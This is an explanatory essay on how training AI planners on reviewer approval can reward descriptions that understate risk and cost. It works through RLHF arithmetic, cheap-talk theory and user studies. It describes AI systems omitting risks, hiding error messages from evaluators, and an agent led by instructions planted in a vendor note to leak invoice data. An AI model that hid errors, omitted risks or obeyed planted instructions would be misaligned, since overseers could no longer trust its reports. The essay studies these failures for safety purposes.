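# Approval-based training as an incentive for AI planners to understate risk and cost

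## How approval of a plan becomes a training signal

Approval-based training rewards an AI system when a person, or a model standing in for a person, approves of its output. This creates a problem when the system plans work, because the person approving a plan often knows it only through the system's own description.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to move its customer database to a new server. The system proposes to copy the data during the week, run the old and new databases side by side for two days, and switch over on Saturday night. It says the move has a 2% chance of causing an outage longer than an hour and will take twelve hours of an engineer's time. The head of operations reads the plan and clicks "approve" or "reject".

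The AI system here is the planner, and the head of operations is the reviewer, though a second AI model could also fill that role. The plan description is the text on the page, including the steps, expected effects, declared risk and declared cost. If a developer also uses the reviewer's click in the reward that trains the planner, training will favour descriptions that win approval. A description that declares a 2% risk and a cost of twelve hours may win approval more often than one that declares 8% and thirty hours, regardless of which figures are right.

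### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way of turning approval into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, which became the standard recipe. The researchers first trained a language model to imitate answers that contractors had written. Their team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

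From these comparisons the researchers fitted a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The difference between two numbers gives the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When one answer scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer it, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

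That last stage includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each output the training objective is roughly

reward − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets how heavily drift counts. If training has made a certain plan description ten times as likely as it was at the start, and β is 0.1, the penalty takes about 0.23 points off its reward. As *Alignment Tampering* (2026) explains, the point is to keep the model in the territory where the reward model learned its scores. The penalty makes strange outputs expensive. It does not single out false ones, and changing "8%" to "2%" costs little if the starting model already wrote low figures fairly often.

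Two algorithms are common in this literature, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples outputs, scores them and moves the model in small, limited steps towards the better-scoring ones. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. DPO is easier to run and has become a common choice for models with public weights, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites studies in which carefully tuned PPO does better. Both methods pursue the same objective, so if reviewers keep rejecting frank descriptions of plans and choosing rosy ones, either method will push the planner towards rosy descriptions.

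### True value, judgement and reward

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The plan's true value is what the company gets from the migration, given the real chance of an outage and the real hours. The reviewer's judgement is how good the head of operations thinks the plan is after reading about it. The reward is the number that training uses.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, formalises the gap between the true value of an agent's output and the reward an overseer gives it. An agent produces an output y with true value U(y), and the overseer gives it a reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y), meaning roughly that the agent cannot foresee the overseer's errors, then maximising B(y) amounts to maximising U(y). But B(y) can fail to be an efficient estimate even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent may have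 worked something out while producing y that the overseer never considered. For example, an agent might solve a Sudoku and hand over only part of the solution. The overseer may find other partial solutions without being able to tell whether this one can be completed.

A reader's comment under the entry notes that in the Sudoku case the agent can show the full solution, and an overseer can easily reward it for doing so. In other cases there is no short proof that an output is good, only a proof that it is bad, and the commenter asks how an overseer can elicit these negative arguments. A declared outage risk is one such argument, and the planner has to supply it against its own plan.

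The reward model adds a second gap, between reviewers' judgement and the reward. Developers have no access to the true reward, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, so they train on a rough proxy. In the InstructGPT work, contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on. Some of that disagreement is taste, and random disagreement tends to average out over thousands of comparisons. A consistent preference for plans with low declared risk would not average out, and a reward model that predicts reviewers well would reproduce it.

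The instructions given to raters can also make the reward differ from what the developer cares about. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when the criteria conflicted during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also points out that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternative, not correct. If two descriptions of the migration both understate the outage risk, one of them still goes into the data as the chosen answer.

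The accuracy of a plan's description is separate from the quality of the plan. The migration might be the company's best option even at 8% and thirty hours, because the old server is failing, but a description that states 2% and twelve hours would still be wrong. A reckless plan that skips the backup might come with a truthful warning that it will probably lose a day's orders. A reviewer would be right to reject that plan, but using the rejection as a training signal lowers the reward for the whole text, including the truthful warning.

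Checking accuracy is easier for cost than for risk. Anyone with the timesheets can compare twelve declared hours with the hours worked. But one quiet Saturday night is compatible with both a 2% risk and an 8% risk, so testing the risk figure takes a long run of comparable migrations. Neither check reveals whether the planner "knew" better. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to evaluate honesty. They could not compare a model's output with its belief because they could not read off the belief, so they measured whether its statements were true. Similarly, "understatement" here means that the declared figure is lower than the facts support, whether or not the planner had anything like an intention to mislead.

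### From the approval button to the training data

An approval gate is a rule that a plan runs only if the reviewer approves it. An approval reward is a training reward that rises when the reviewer approves. A company can have either without the other. If the head of operations rejects a migration plan and nobody trains the planner on the rejection, the rejection stops the plan but doesn't change the planner. A developer can also pay people to rate thousands of plans that nobody will carry out, then train the planner on those ratings.

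However, the approval gate can affect the reward even when the reward function doesn't mention approval. If a developer rewards the planner only for completed migrations and keeps the gate in place during training, a rejected plan never completes, so the planner gets a reward only if its plan is approved.

More direct routes from approval to training include these:

- People rate plans for the developer, either by comparing two plans for the same task or by scoring one plan on a scale. Lambert describes comparisons as the common practice, with scores often kept alongside them.
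- The developer logs what users accept and reject in ordinary use, and trains on the log. Lambert gives the image generator Midjourney as an example of a company that fine-tunes on users' selections, and notes that chat products collect thumbs up and thumbs down. Whether such data goes into training or only into evaluation varies by product. He does not document the practice for the accept and reject buttons of coding tools, so for planners this route is plausible rather than established.
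- A reward model learns from a batch of reviewers' decisions and then scores new plans in their place. A habit that reviewers showed on a few thousand plans can then affect training on many plans that no person has read.
- The developer keeps the approved or top-scoring plans and trains the planner to imitate them. When a reward model does the selecting, the technique is called rejection sampling.

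Approval can also shape a planner through imitation, which is easy to overlook because it can happen without reinforcement learning. A team that saves approved proposals as "good examples" for the next version of the planner is selecting for approval. If proposals with frank descriptions of risk and cost fail review more often, fewer of them end up in the collection.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

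The idea of building agents around approval predates today's chatbots. Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, proposed it in the 2010s in *Approval directed agents*, an essay available on Arbital. His agent, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano presented this as an alternative to an agent that pursues a goal of its own. He argued that if Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would behave half-heartedly and someone would soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the problem.

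Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so he can have hours to think, assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight, which puts him in a far better position than the head of operations. In a follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano stated that an overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows, but nothing more, to rate an action well enough. A reviewer who learns about the outage risk only from the planner's description does not meet that condition if the planner has left something out.

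Christiano recognised that Hugh might rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take such actions. He hoped to avoid this by making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that searching for Hugh's mistakes would not itself earn approval. Standard RLHF lacks this safeguard because it scores the finished answer. In the follow-up, he warned more strongly that once an agent trains on real ratings, its actions will be optimised to the point where merely looking at them distorts the human's judgement. He reported that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

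Christiano also described a case where the overseer knows more than the agent and the ratings still go wrong. Arthur, the agent, must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives, however bad a collapse would be, because driving is 99% likely to be the best action. Christiano proposed either rewarding only the action that was best given the information available beforehand, or rating wrongly crossing very low and penalizing excessive caution only slightly. An approve-or-reject click has the same defect as Hugh's 0-or-1 scale, since it records both a plan that runs slightly over budget and a plan that could destroy the database as "reject".

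William Saunders made the closest early statement of the claim about understated risk in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. Christiano had raised the possibility of training an agent to output an action with an explanation, and rewarding the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation was. Saunders objected that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. In those cases, the agent will tend either to choose actions that are easy to explain but not necessarily good, or to choose actions that look good and withhold the explanation. He suggested rating the action before reading its explanation, but in light of all earlier explanations, and rewarding only information that was new to the overseer. He conceded that this would make training much harder, since each type of explanation would earn a high reward only once. All of these essays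 are arguments about what an optimiser would do, and none reports an experiment.

### The claim in three premises

Applied to planners, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Reviewers approve a plan more often when its description understates risk or cost.
2. Training finds such descriptions and reinforces them.
3. Nothing else in the reward offsets the gain.

No known experiment has trained a planner on approval of its plans and then compared the risks and costs it declared with what happened. The evidence for each premise therefore comes from related cases.

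The first premise is about people, or the models that replace them, and it could be false. A reviewer who has been through a few migrations may distrust a 2% risk estimate and prefer the plan that gives 8%. The InstructGPT results also show that training on human ratings can coincide with better accuracy. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the model they started from. That comparison covers the whole training recipe, including the stage of imitating human answers, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the ratings. Raters on such tasks can also check answers against the source text, while the head of operations has no such text for checking the outage risk.

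The second premise holds only if the planner already writes low figures sometimes. Developers usually collect ratings on outputs from the model they are training or a closely related one, and if every description gives the full 8%, reviewers have no lower figure to prefer. The reward model must then learn the reviewers' preference, and the extra reward must outweigh the penalty for drifting from the original model.

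The third premise depends on what else the developer rewards. Lambert describes RLHF as only one part of current practice, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, decides the score. A check that the migration finished would not discourage the planner from understating risk, because it would get the same reward for a successful Saturday migration whether it had declared a 2% or an 8% risk. A check that compared declared hours with logged hours would directly discourage it from understating the hours.

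## Why rewarding approval can favour understatement: the theory

Simple arithmetic shows when an approval reward favours understatement. Suppose the database migration has an 8% chance of a long outage, and the planner can describe the same plan with or without that risk. Reviewers approve the plan 50% of the time when the description states the risk and 90% of the time when it leaves the risk out. All figures for the migration are illustrative.

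If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, the accurate version earns 0.5 on average and the omission earns 0.9. That assumes nobody notices. Now let d be the probability that the reviewer detects the omission. When she does, she rejects the plan and the planner loses a further penalty k. The omission then earns

0.9(1 − d) − kd

which is more than 0.5 as long as

d < 0.4 / (0.9 + k)

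With no penalty beyond the rejection itself (k = 0), omitting the risk raises the planner's expected reward unless reviewers catch at least 44% of omissions. The threshold falls to 21% if the penalty equals the reward for an approval (k = 1), and to 10% if it is three times that reward (k = 3). Models of a game between an agent and a monitor produce similar conditions.

An approve-or-reject button sets k, the extra penalty for a caught omission, at zero because it records the omission as an ordinary rejection. The developer has to add any penalty separately, and a heavy one also reduces the reward for accuracy if reviewers sometimes penalise accurate descriptions by mistake. If k is 3 and reviewers wrongly penalise 5% of accurate descriptions, the accurate version earns only about 0.33, and the detection rate needed to deter omission rises from 10% to 15%.

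The threshold also depends on how much reviewers mind the risk. If they approved the accurate version 80% of the time, catching 11% of omissions would be enough to deter omission, even without a penalty. If they preferred the accurate version, the planner would have no incentive to omit the risk.

### How far training moves the planner

Knowing which description earns more gives the direction of training, but not how far it goes. That depends on β, the weight on the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from a standard result about the optimum of this kind of training. Each output's starting probability gets multiplied by exp(reward/β), and the results are then rescaled so that they add up to 1. (They use the letter β for the inverse of the quantity meant here, so a larger β in their paper means stronger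 training.)

Suppose the planner starts by omitting the risk in 20% of its descriptions, reviewers never detect the omission, and omitting the risk earns 0.4 more reward. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of omission by e⁴, or about 55, and the planner ends up omitting the risk 93% of the time. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by only 2.2, and the planner omits the risk 36% of the time. The same reviewer bias can therefore produce a planner that omits the risk nearly always or about a third of the time, depending on β.

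Detection reduces the effect without eliminating it. If reviewers catch 30% of omissions and there is no extra penalty, the share at β = 0.1 is 48%, still more than double the initial 20%. If they catch half, which is above the 44% threshold, omission becomes the worse choice, but the share only falls to 13%. Adding a penalty of 1 reduces the share more, to 4% at 30% detection.

The result also depends on how often the planner omits the risk before training. With β = 0.1 and no detection, a planner that starts by omitting it in 1% of descriptions ends up omitting it in 36%. A planner that never omits it stays at zero, because zero multiplied by 55 is still zero. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about models that are confident in their answers, where training has little to amplify because nearly all the outputs are already of one type.

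Training each new version of the planner to imitate the approved descriptions would be enough to increase omissions, even if the planner had no intention to deceive and no idea what the reviewer was thinking. Reviewers approve omissions 1.8 times as often as accurate descriptions, so each round multiplies the odds of omission by 1.8. The share of descriptions with omissions rises from 20% to 31% after one round and 83% after five.

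I have so far treated all omissions as equally persuasive.

In practice, some omissions will be clumsy and others smooth. Suppose nine in ten are clumsy and get a reward of 0.4, while one in ten is smooth and gets 0.9. The average omission then scores 0.45, less than the 0.5 for an accurate description, and weak training (β = 0.5) lowers the share of omissions slightly, from 20% to 19%. Strong training (β = 0.1) raises it to 59%, nearly all of it smooth omissions. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the change in each group's share depends on the average of exp(reward/β) within each group, and that a few very high-scoring outputs can dominate that average as training gets stronger. A developer who checked only that omissions score worse on average would miss this effect.

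The researchers themselves apply the theory to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers per question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others.

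The mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, so it should also apply to descriptions of plans, though the 30–40% figure does not. That figure also means that the reward models favoured correction on most questions. The formula assumes unlimited comparison data and training run to its exact optimum. Real training only approximates these conditions, so the percentages for the migration show how the quantities interact and don't predict what a particular planner would do.

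### Rewarding results as well as approval

Rewarding the planner for how the migration turns out may not remove its incentive to omit risks or costs. If the plan still needs approval, the reward becomes approval multiplied by the plan's result, so an omission that makes approval more likely can still increase the expected reward.

Suppose a successful migration is worth 10 and a long outage costs 50. With an 8% chance of an outage, the expected result is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 5.2. If the planner describes the risk accurately, the plan is approved half the time, for an expected reward of 2.6. If it omits the risk, the plan is approved 90% of the time, for an expected reward of about 4.7. The planner gains from more frequent approval whenever a plan's expected result is positive.

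If an outage would cost 200, the expected result is −6.8, and the planner does better with the description that gets rejected more often. So rewarding results discourages the planner from overselling plans that are bad on average. But a reviewer can have good reasons to reject a plan with a positive expected result. For example, another team may have a plan worth 8, which doesn't count towards the planner's reward. If the planner instead received the value of whatever the company did after a rejection, omission would increase the planner's reward only when its own plan was better than the alternative. With its own plan worth 5.2 and the alternative worth 8, the planner would do better with the accurate description.

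Hindsight feedback, where the reviewer rates the plan after seeing a real or simulated outcome, works differently because it changes the rating itself.

### When overstating pays

The incentive can also favour overstatement, particularly of cost. Suppose the planner knows only that the migration will take between 20 and 60 hours, with every figure in that range equally likely. The chance of approval is 1 − c/100, where c is the declared number of hours. The developer runs every plan in a test environment, approved or not, and subtracts q from the reward if the work takes longer than declared.

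| Declared hours | Chance of approval | Chance of overrun | Average reward, q = 0.2 | Average reward, q = 0.4 | Average reward, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 60% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each extra declared hour reduces the planner's approval by 0.01 and its expected penalties by q/40. When q is below 0.4, the loss of approval is larger, so the planner declares 20 hours, a figure it is almost certain to exceed. When q is above 0.4, it declares 60. At exactly 0.4, every figure in the range gives it the same expected reward. It therefore never has a reason to prefer 40, which is the average and arguably the most useful single number for the reviewer.

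The sudden jump depends on penalising overruns on rejected plans as well. If only approved plans run, the best declaration stays at 20 hours until q reaches a third, then rises gradually to 60 at q = 1, passing through 40 only at q = 0.5. Either way, a penalty for overruns replaces one bias with another unless the developer happens to set it at the right level.

Something similar could happen with risk if the planner loses reward whenever an undeclared problem occurs. The planner would then have an incentive to list every conceivable problem, provided that long lists don't make reviewers less likely to approve the plan.

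### What follows from a partial view

The head of operations lacks a fact that the planner has. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general treatment of this situation. People who rate ChatGPT's answers, for example, don't see the web pages it consulted, though previous mathematical work on RLHF had assumed that evaluators see everything relevant. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whatever looks better under that belief.

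For any course of events, let G be its true value and G_obs the value that the evaluator expects after seeing their part of it. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Averaging over everything an AI system's policy leads to gives a true value J, an apparent value J_obs, and an average for each error. (A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions.)

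Lang and colleagues then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value. The system gives up something of real worth to make a good impression. Their example is a doctoral student who spends an entire supervision meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

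When the evaluator's view is a fixed function of what happened, RLHF with unlimited data selects a policy that maximises J_obs. By the main theorem, a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximises J but not J_obs.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J must increase. This requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. A rise in overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

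The theorem holds whether or not the evaluator's beliefs are sensible, and the argument extends to DPO. But it follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show how large the failure is or how often the two kinds of best policy differ. Lang and colleagues also construct cases where the best policy looks better than it is, and where a poor policy is better than it looks, so misleading appearances and bad choices don't always occur together.

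### Hiding an installation error

In one of their worked examples, an AI agent installs software. It first installs some drivers, worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install a second package called CUDA, which is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also run the second installation with error messages switched off, in which case a failure is worth −5 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes having errors hidden.

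The evaluator sees only the log. If it mentions the drivers and nothing else, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. Let p_H be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. When the installation is likely enough to succeed to be worth trying, RLHF selects the policy of hiding errors if

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure would still reward hiding it. A failure shown in the log is worth −4, counting the drivers. A silent log is worth 1 if the agent stopped and −5 if it hid a failure. At 80% suspicion, this averages −3.8, which is still better than −4.

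Their formulas give these values for r = 1:

| What the agent does after the drivers | True value (50% chance of success, p_H = 0.5) | Apparent value | True value (10% chance of success, p_H = 0.9) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the case with a 50% chance of success, the agent should install the package openly, but hiding errors, a form of deceptive inflation, looks a full point better to the evaluator. In the case with a 10% chance, the agent should stop, but the evaluator is so suspicious that stopping looks like a cover-up. RLHF therefore selects an open installation that will probably fail. The agent does harm to show that it has nothing to hide, which is called overjustification. A planner facing a very suspicious reviewer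 might similarly add expensive, unnecessary tests to the migration.

Lang and colleagues also ran the learning process with a simulated evaluator, fitting a reward model to its choices and computing the best policy for that model. In this example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted. They then told the learning algorithm what the evaluator could see and believed. This produced the best policy in three of four test settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. The evaluator and the environment were tiny and artificial, so the experiment confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about people.

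This model also does not directly cover a planner that writes its own description. The evaluator's observations depend on the state of the environment, and Lang and colleagues explicitly leave out the case where an AI system tells people how things went, which they expect to be an additional problem. One could count the text of the description as part of the state, much as their example treats a hidden failure and a visible one as different states. The algebra would then seem to hold, but they do not make this extension.

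### Would a rational reviewer see through it?

Economists' standard objection to arguments like these is that a sensible reviewer knows the planner gains from approval and will discount what it says. If every planner claims a 2% risk, the reviewer will ignore the claim, and the planner will gain nothing by making it.

The classic model is from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes a decision that affects both. Economists call this cheap talk, since the sender can say anything at no cost. The receiver has rational expectations, so she interprets each message in light of who would send it. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and under certain assumptions communication is more informative the closer the two sides' interests are. (Kono and Kandori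 (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected it, but the theorem stands.)

For example, suppose again that the migration will take between 20 and 60 hours, but the planner now knows the exact figure. The planner wants the reviewer to assume five hours less than the true figure, while she wants to assume the true figure itself. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the gap between what she assumes and what they want her to assume. The planner can then credibly convey at most whether the job will take less or more than 50 hours. The reviewer assumes 35 hours if the message is "less" and 55 if it is "more". If the job will take exactly 50 hours, the planner wants her to assume 45, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the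 planner wanted her to assume ten hours less than the true figure, it couldn't credibly convey anything.

A lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare describes two extreme cases. When the sender and receiver have common interests, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the messages convey no information. A planner trained only on approval is close to the second case. It gains from approval whether the risk is 2% or 20%, so it would use any wording that raised approval for every plan. A rational reviewer would then ignore the wording and treat each plan as average, so she would no longer be fooled but still wouldn't learn the plan's risk.

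The objection is stronger when the reviewer can verify claims. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed this case in 1981. In their models, senders can withhold information but can't lie. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's projected lifetime costs. A wary customer will wonder what the salesman left out.

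Suppose migration plans carry a risk of 2%, 4%, 6% or 8%, all equally common, and a planner can either prove its figure or say nothing. If every planner stayed silent, reviewers would assume the average, 5%, so planners with risks of 2% and 4% would disclose them. Reviewers would then assume an average of 7% for the silent planners, so those with a risk of 6% would disclose too. Reviewers could then infer that any planner still silent had a risk of 8%, and it would gain nothing by staying silent, a result economists call unravelling.

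The incentive to disclose depends on the reviewer knowing that the planner has a figure to disclose. If half of all planners have made no estimate, a silent planner may have nothing to report. Reviewers would then put the risk of a silent plan at about 5.7%, so planners with a risk of 6% or 8% would both keep quiet. A reviewer can't tell from the plan whether an AI planner never worked out the chance of an outage or worked it out and omitted it.

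In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Between them, senders can lie, but lying has a downside for them, for instance because of random audits and penalties. The migration example falls between the two ends because of its detection rate d and penalty k.

### Why a fixed reward model does not discount

These results assume that the receiver adjusts to the sender, but a reward model fitted to last year's decisions gives the same description the same score no matter how many planners have started using it.

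Suppose that half of all migration plans carry a serious risk and half carry none, and that planners with safe plans truthfully report no serious risk. If planners leave the risk out of 20% of the risky plans, one in six of the descriptions that mention no risk comes from a risky plan. Reviewers approve 90% of these descriptions. Once training has raised the omission rate to 93%, nearly half of the descriptions that mention no risk come from risky plans. Reviewers who knew this, and whose approval fell in proportion to their suspicion, would approve only 75%. The old reward model would still score the descriptions as if reviewers approved 90%.

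Collecting fresh ratings only partly solves the problem. If the developer kept updating the reward model with the decisions of reviewers who always knew the current omission rate, that rate would settle at about 79% instead of 93% (with β = 0.1 and no detection of individual omissions). An omission would still raise a risky plan's chance of approval by making the plan look safe. Reviewers would also approve fewer truthful descriptions of safe plans, 77% instead of 90%.

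With such reviewers, a planner would win approval for 74% of its plans overall whether it always disclosed the risk or never did, so it gains nothing by omitting risks across the board. Lang and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator knows the system's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, apparent value equals true value and the problem disappears, but they regard those conditions as unrealistic. Even with well-informed reviewers, training on individual ratings compares one description with another under the beliefs reviewers hold at the time, and the description that omits the risk is rated higher.

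Lang and colleagues also show that no change in how evaluators choose can solve the problem in every case. In their counterexample, the evaluator can't distinguish the best outcome from a worse one, and the best action occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. Whatever the evaluator prefers, RLHF picks one of the other two actions.

People don't always discount silence as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested disclosure in a simple laboratory game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so withholding was a reasonable response.

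Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, added receivers who believe whatever they hear to a model where the sender's and receiver's interests partly align. The sender's language became inflated and decisions were biased, but the messages carried more precise information than when every receiver was strategic. Similarly, a planner that always declared a quarter of the true risk would mislead a trusting reviewer about every plan, but a reviewer who knew the pattern could recover the true risk by multiplying by four.

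The rational-reviewer objection is therefore most convincing where reviewers regularly learn how approved plans turned out, can check what the planner declared, and supply new ratings that replace the old ones. A company that keeps timesheets can meet those conditions for declared hours. The objection is weakest when a planner declares a small risk for a migration, contractors rate that declaration once and never hear about the migration again, and a reward model then scores it thousands of times.

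## Do reviewers favour plans that understate risk and cost?

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers approve a migration plan much more often when its description leaves out the outage risk. Real reviewers will behave like that only if reading about a risk or a high cost makes them less willing to approve, and if they miss a good share of the risks and costs that a description leaves out. If either condition is false, the planner has little to gain from leaving anything out.

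No known study has tested this directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same AI-written plan, with accurate risk and cost figures for one group and lower figures for the other, and counting the approvals. The studies below each test part of the question. None involved training a model, and in many, people judged something other than a plan.

### Trust in plans that look right

The closest match to the head of operations is in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). Its participants, 248 after exclusions, were recruited online and worked through six everyday tasks with an AI assistant built on GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. At the planning stage, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

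Three of the six plans had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule to participants.

About half of the participants had no way to edit the plans. Their answers, set beside what happened when the plans ran, look like this:

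| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79–89% | 72–78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 42–44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 89–95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 91–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6–23% |

(The ranges cover two groups, one for which the plan ran automatically and one that could step in while it ran.)

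Participants trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. Across all tasks and groups, the correlation between plan quality and trust was only 0.056. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

The researchers count trust in any flawed plan as misplaced, which is a bit harsh for the credit card plan, since it worked about three times out of four. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because it never worked and at least 80% of participants trusted it. After it had run, more than half of them still trusted the result.

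Letting people edit the plans helped little. Most people who could edit did so at least once, but the currency task still succeeded only 10–13% of the time, and edits made the three correct plans slightly worse on average.

These results are mainly evidence about whether reviewers notice problems. A badly structured step differs from an understated risk, but it should be easier to catch, because participants had all the information they needed to spot it. The head of operations can't find the missing six percentage points by reading the plan more carefully. But she has more reason to be careful than the participants, who were paid crowdworkers in a simulation, because her own database is at risk.

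Participants also rated how risky each task felt, and they tended to trust plans less when they perceived more risk (a correlation of −0.293). But the plans declared no risk figures, and a participant who already distrusted the assistant might have rated everything as riskier. The correlation doesn't show what would happen if a planner changed a stated risk from 8% to 2%.

### Approving with less information

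*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied how much reviewers could see. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

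Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided them equally among four interfaces:

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| C1 | The description plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
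| C2 | All of that, the user's original restriction, and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| C3 | The same facts as C2, arranged around the combined effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The third column shows the false approval rate, the share of bad outputs that reviewers approve. It more than halves between C0 and C3, while approvals of harmless requests fall by only about six points.

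If each approval had earned the agent a reward, it would have been rewarded for 73% of its requests under C0 and 55% under C3. Most of the difference comes from requests that reviewers should have refused. An agent that made only harmless requests would have earned about the same reward under either interface. This is roughly the pattern that the argument about planners depends on, because brevity increases the reward most when a fuller description would give reviewers a reason to refuse.

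However, the agent in this study did not control what the reviewer saw. The researchers chose the interface, and the facts in C3 came from a monitor that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. A planner that writes its own description might leave one risk out of an otherwise full page, which may still look more complete than C0's single line. The study also had only 20 people per interface, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. After statistical adjustment, they put the advantage of C3 over C2 at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. The safer conclusion is that giving reviewers more facts helped, and arranging the facts well may have helped further.

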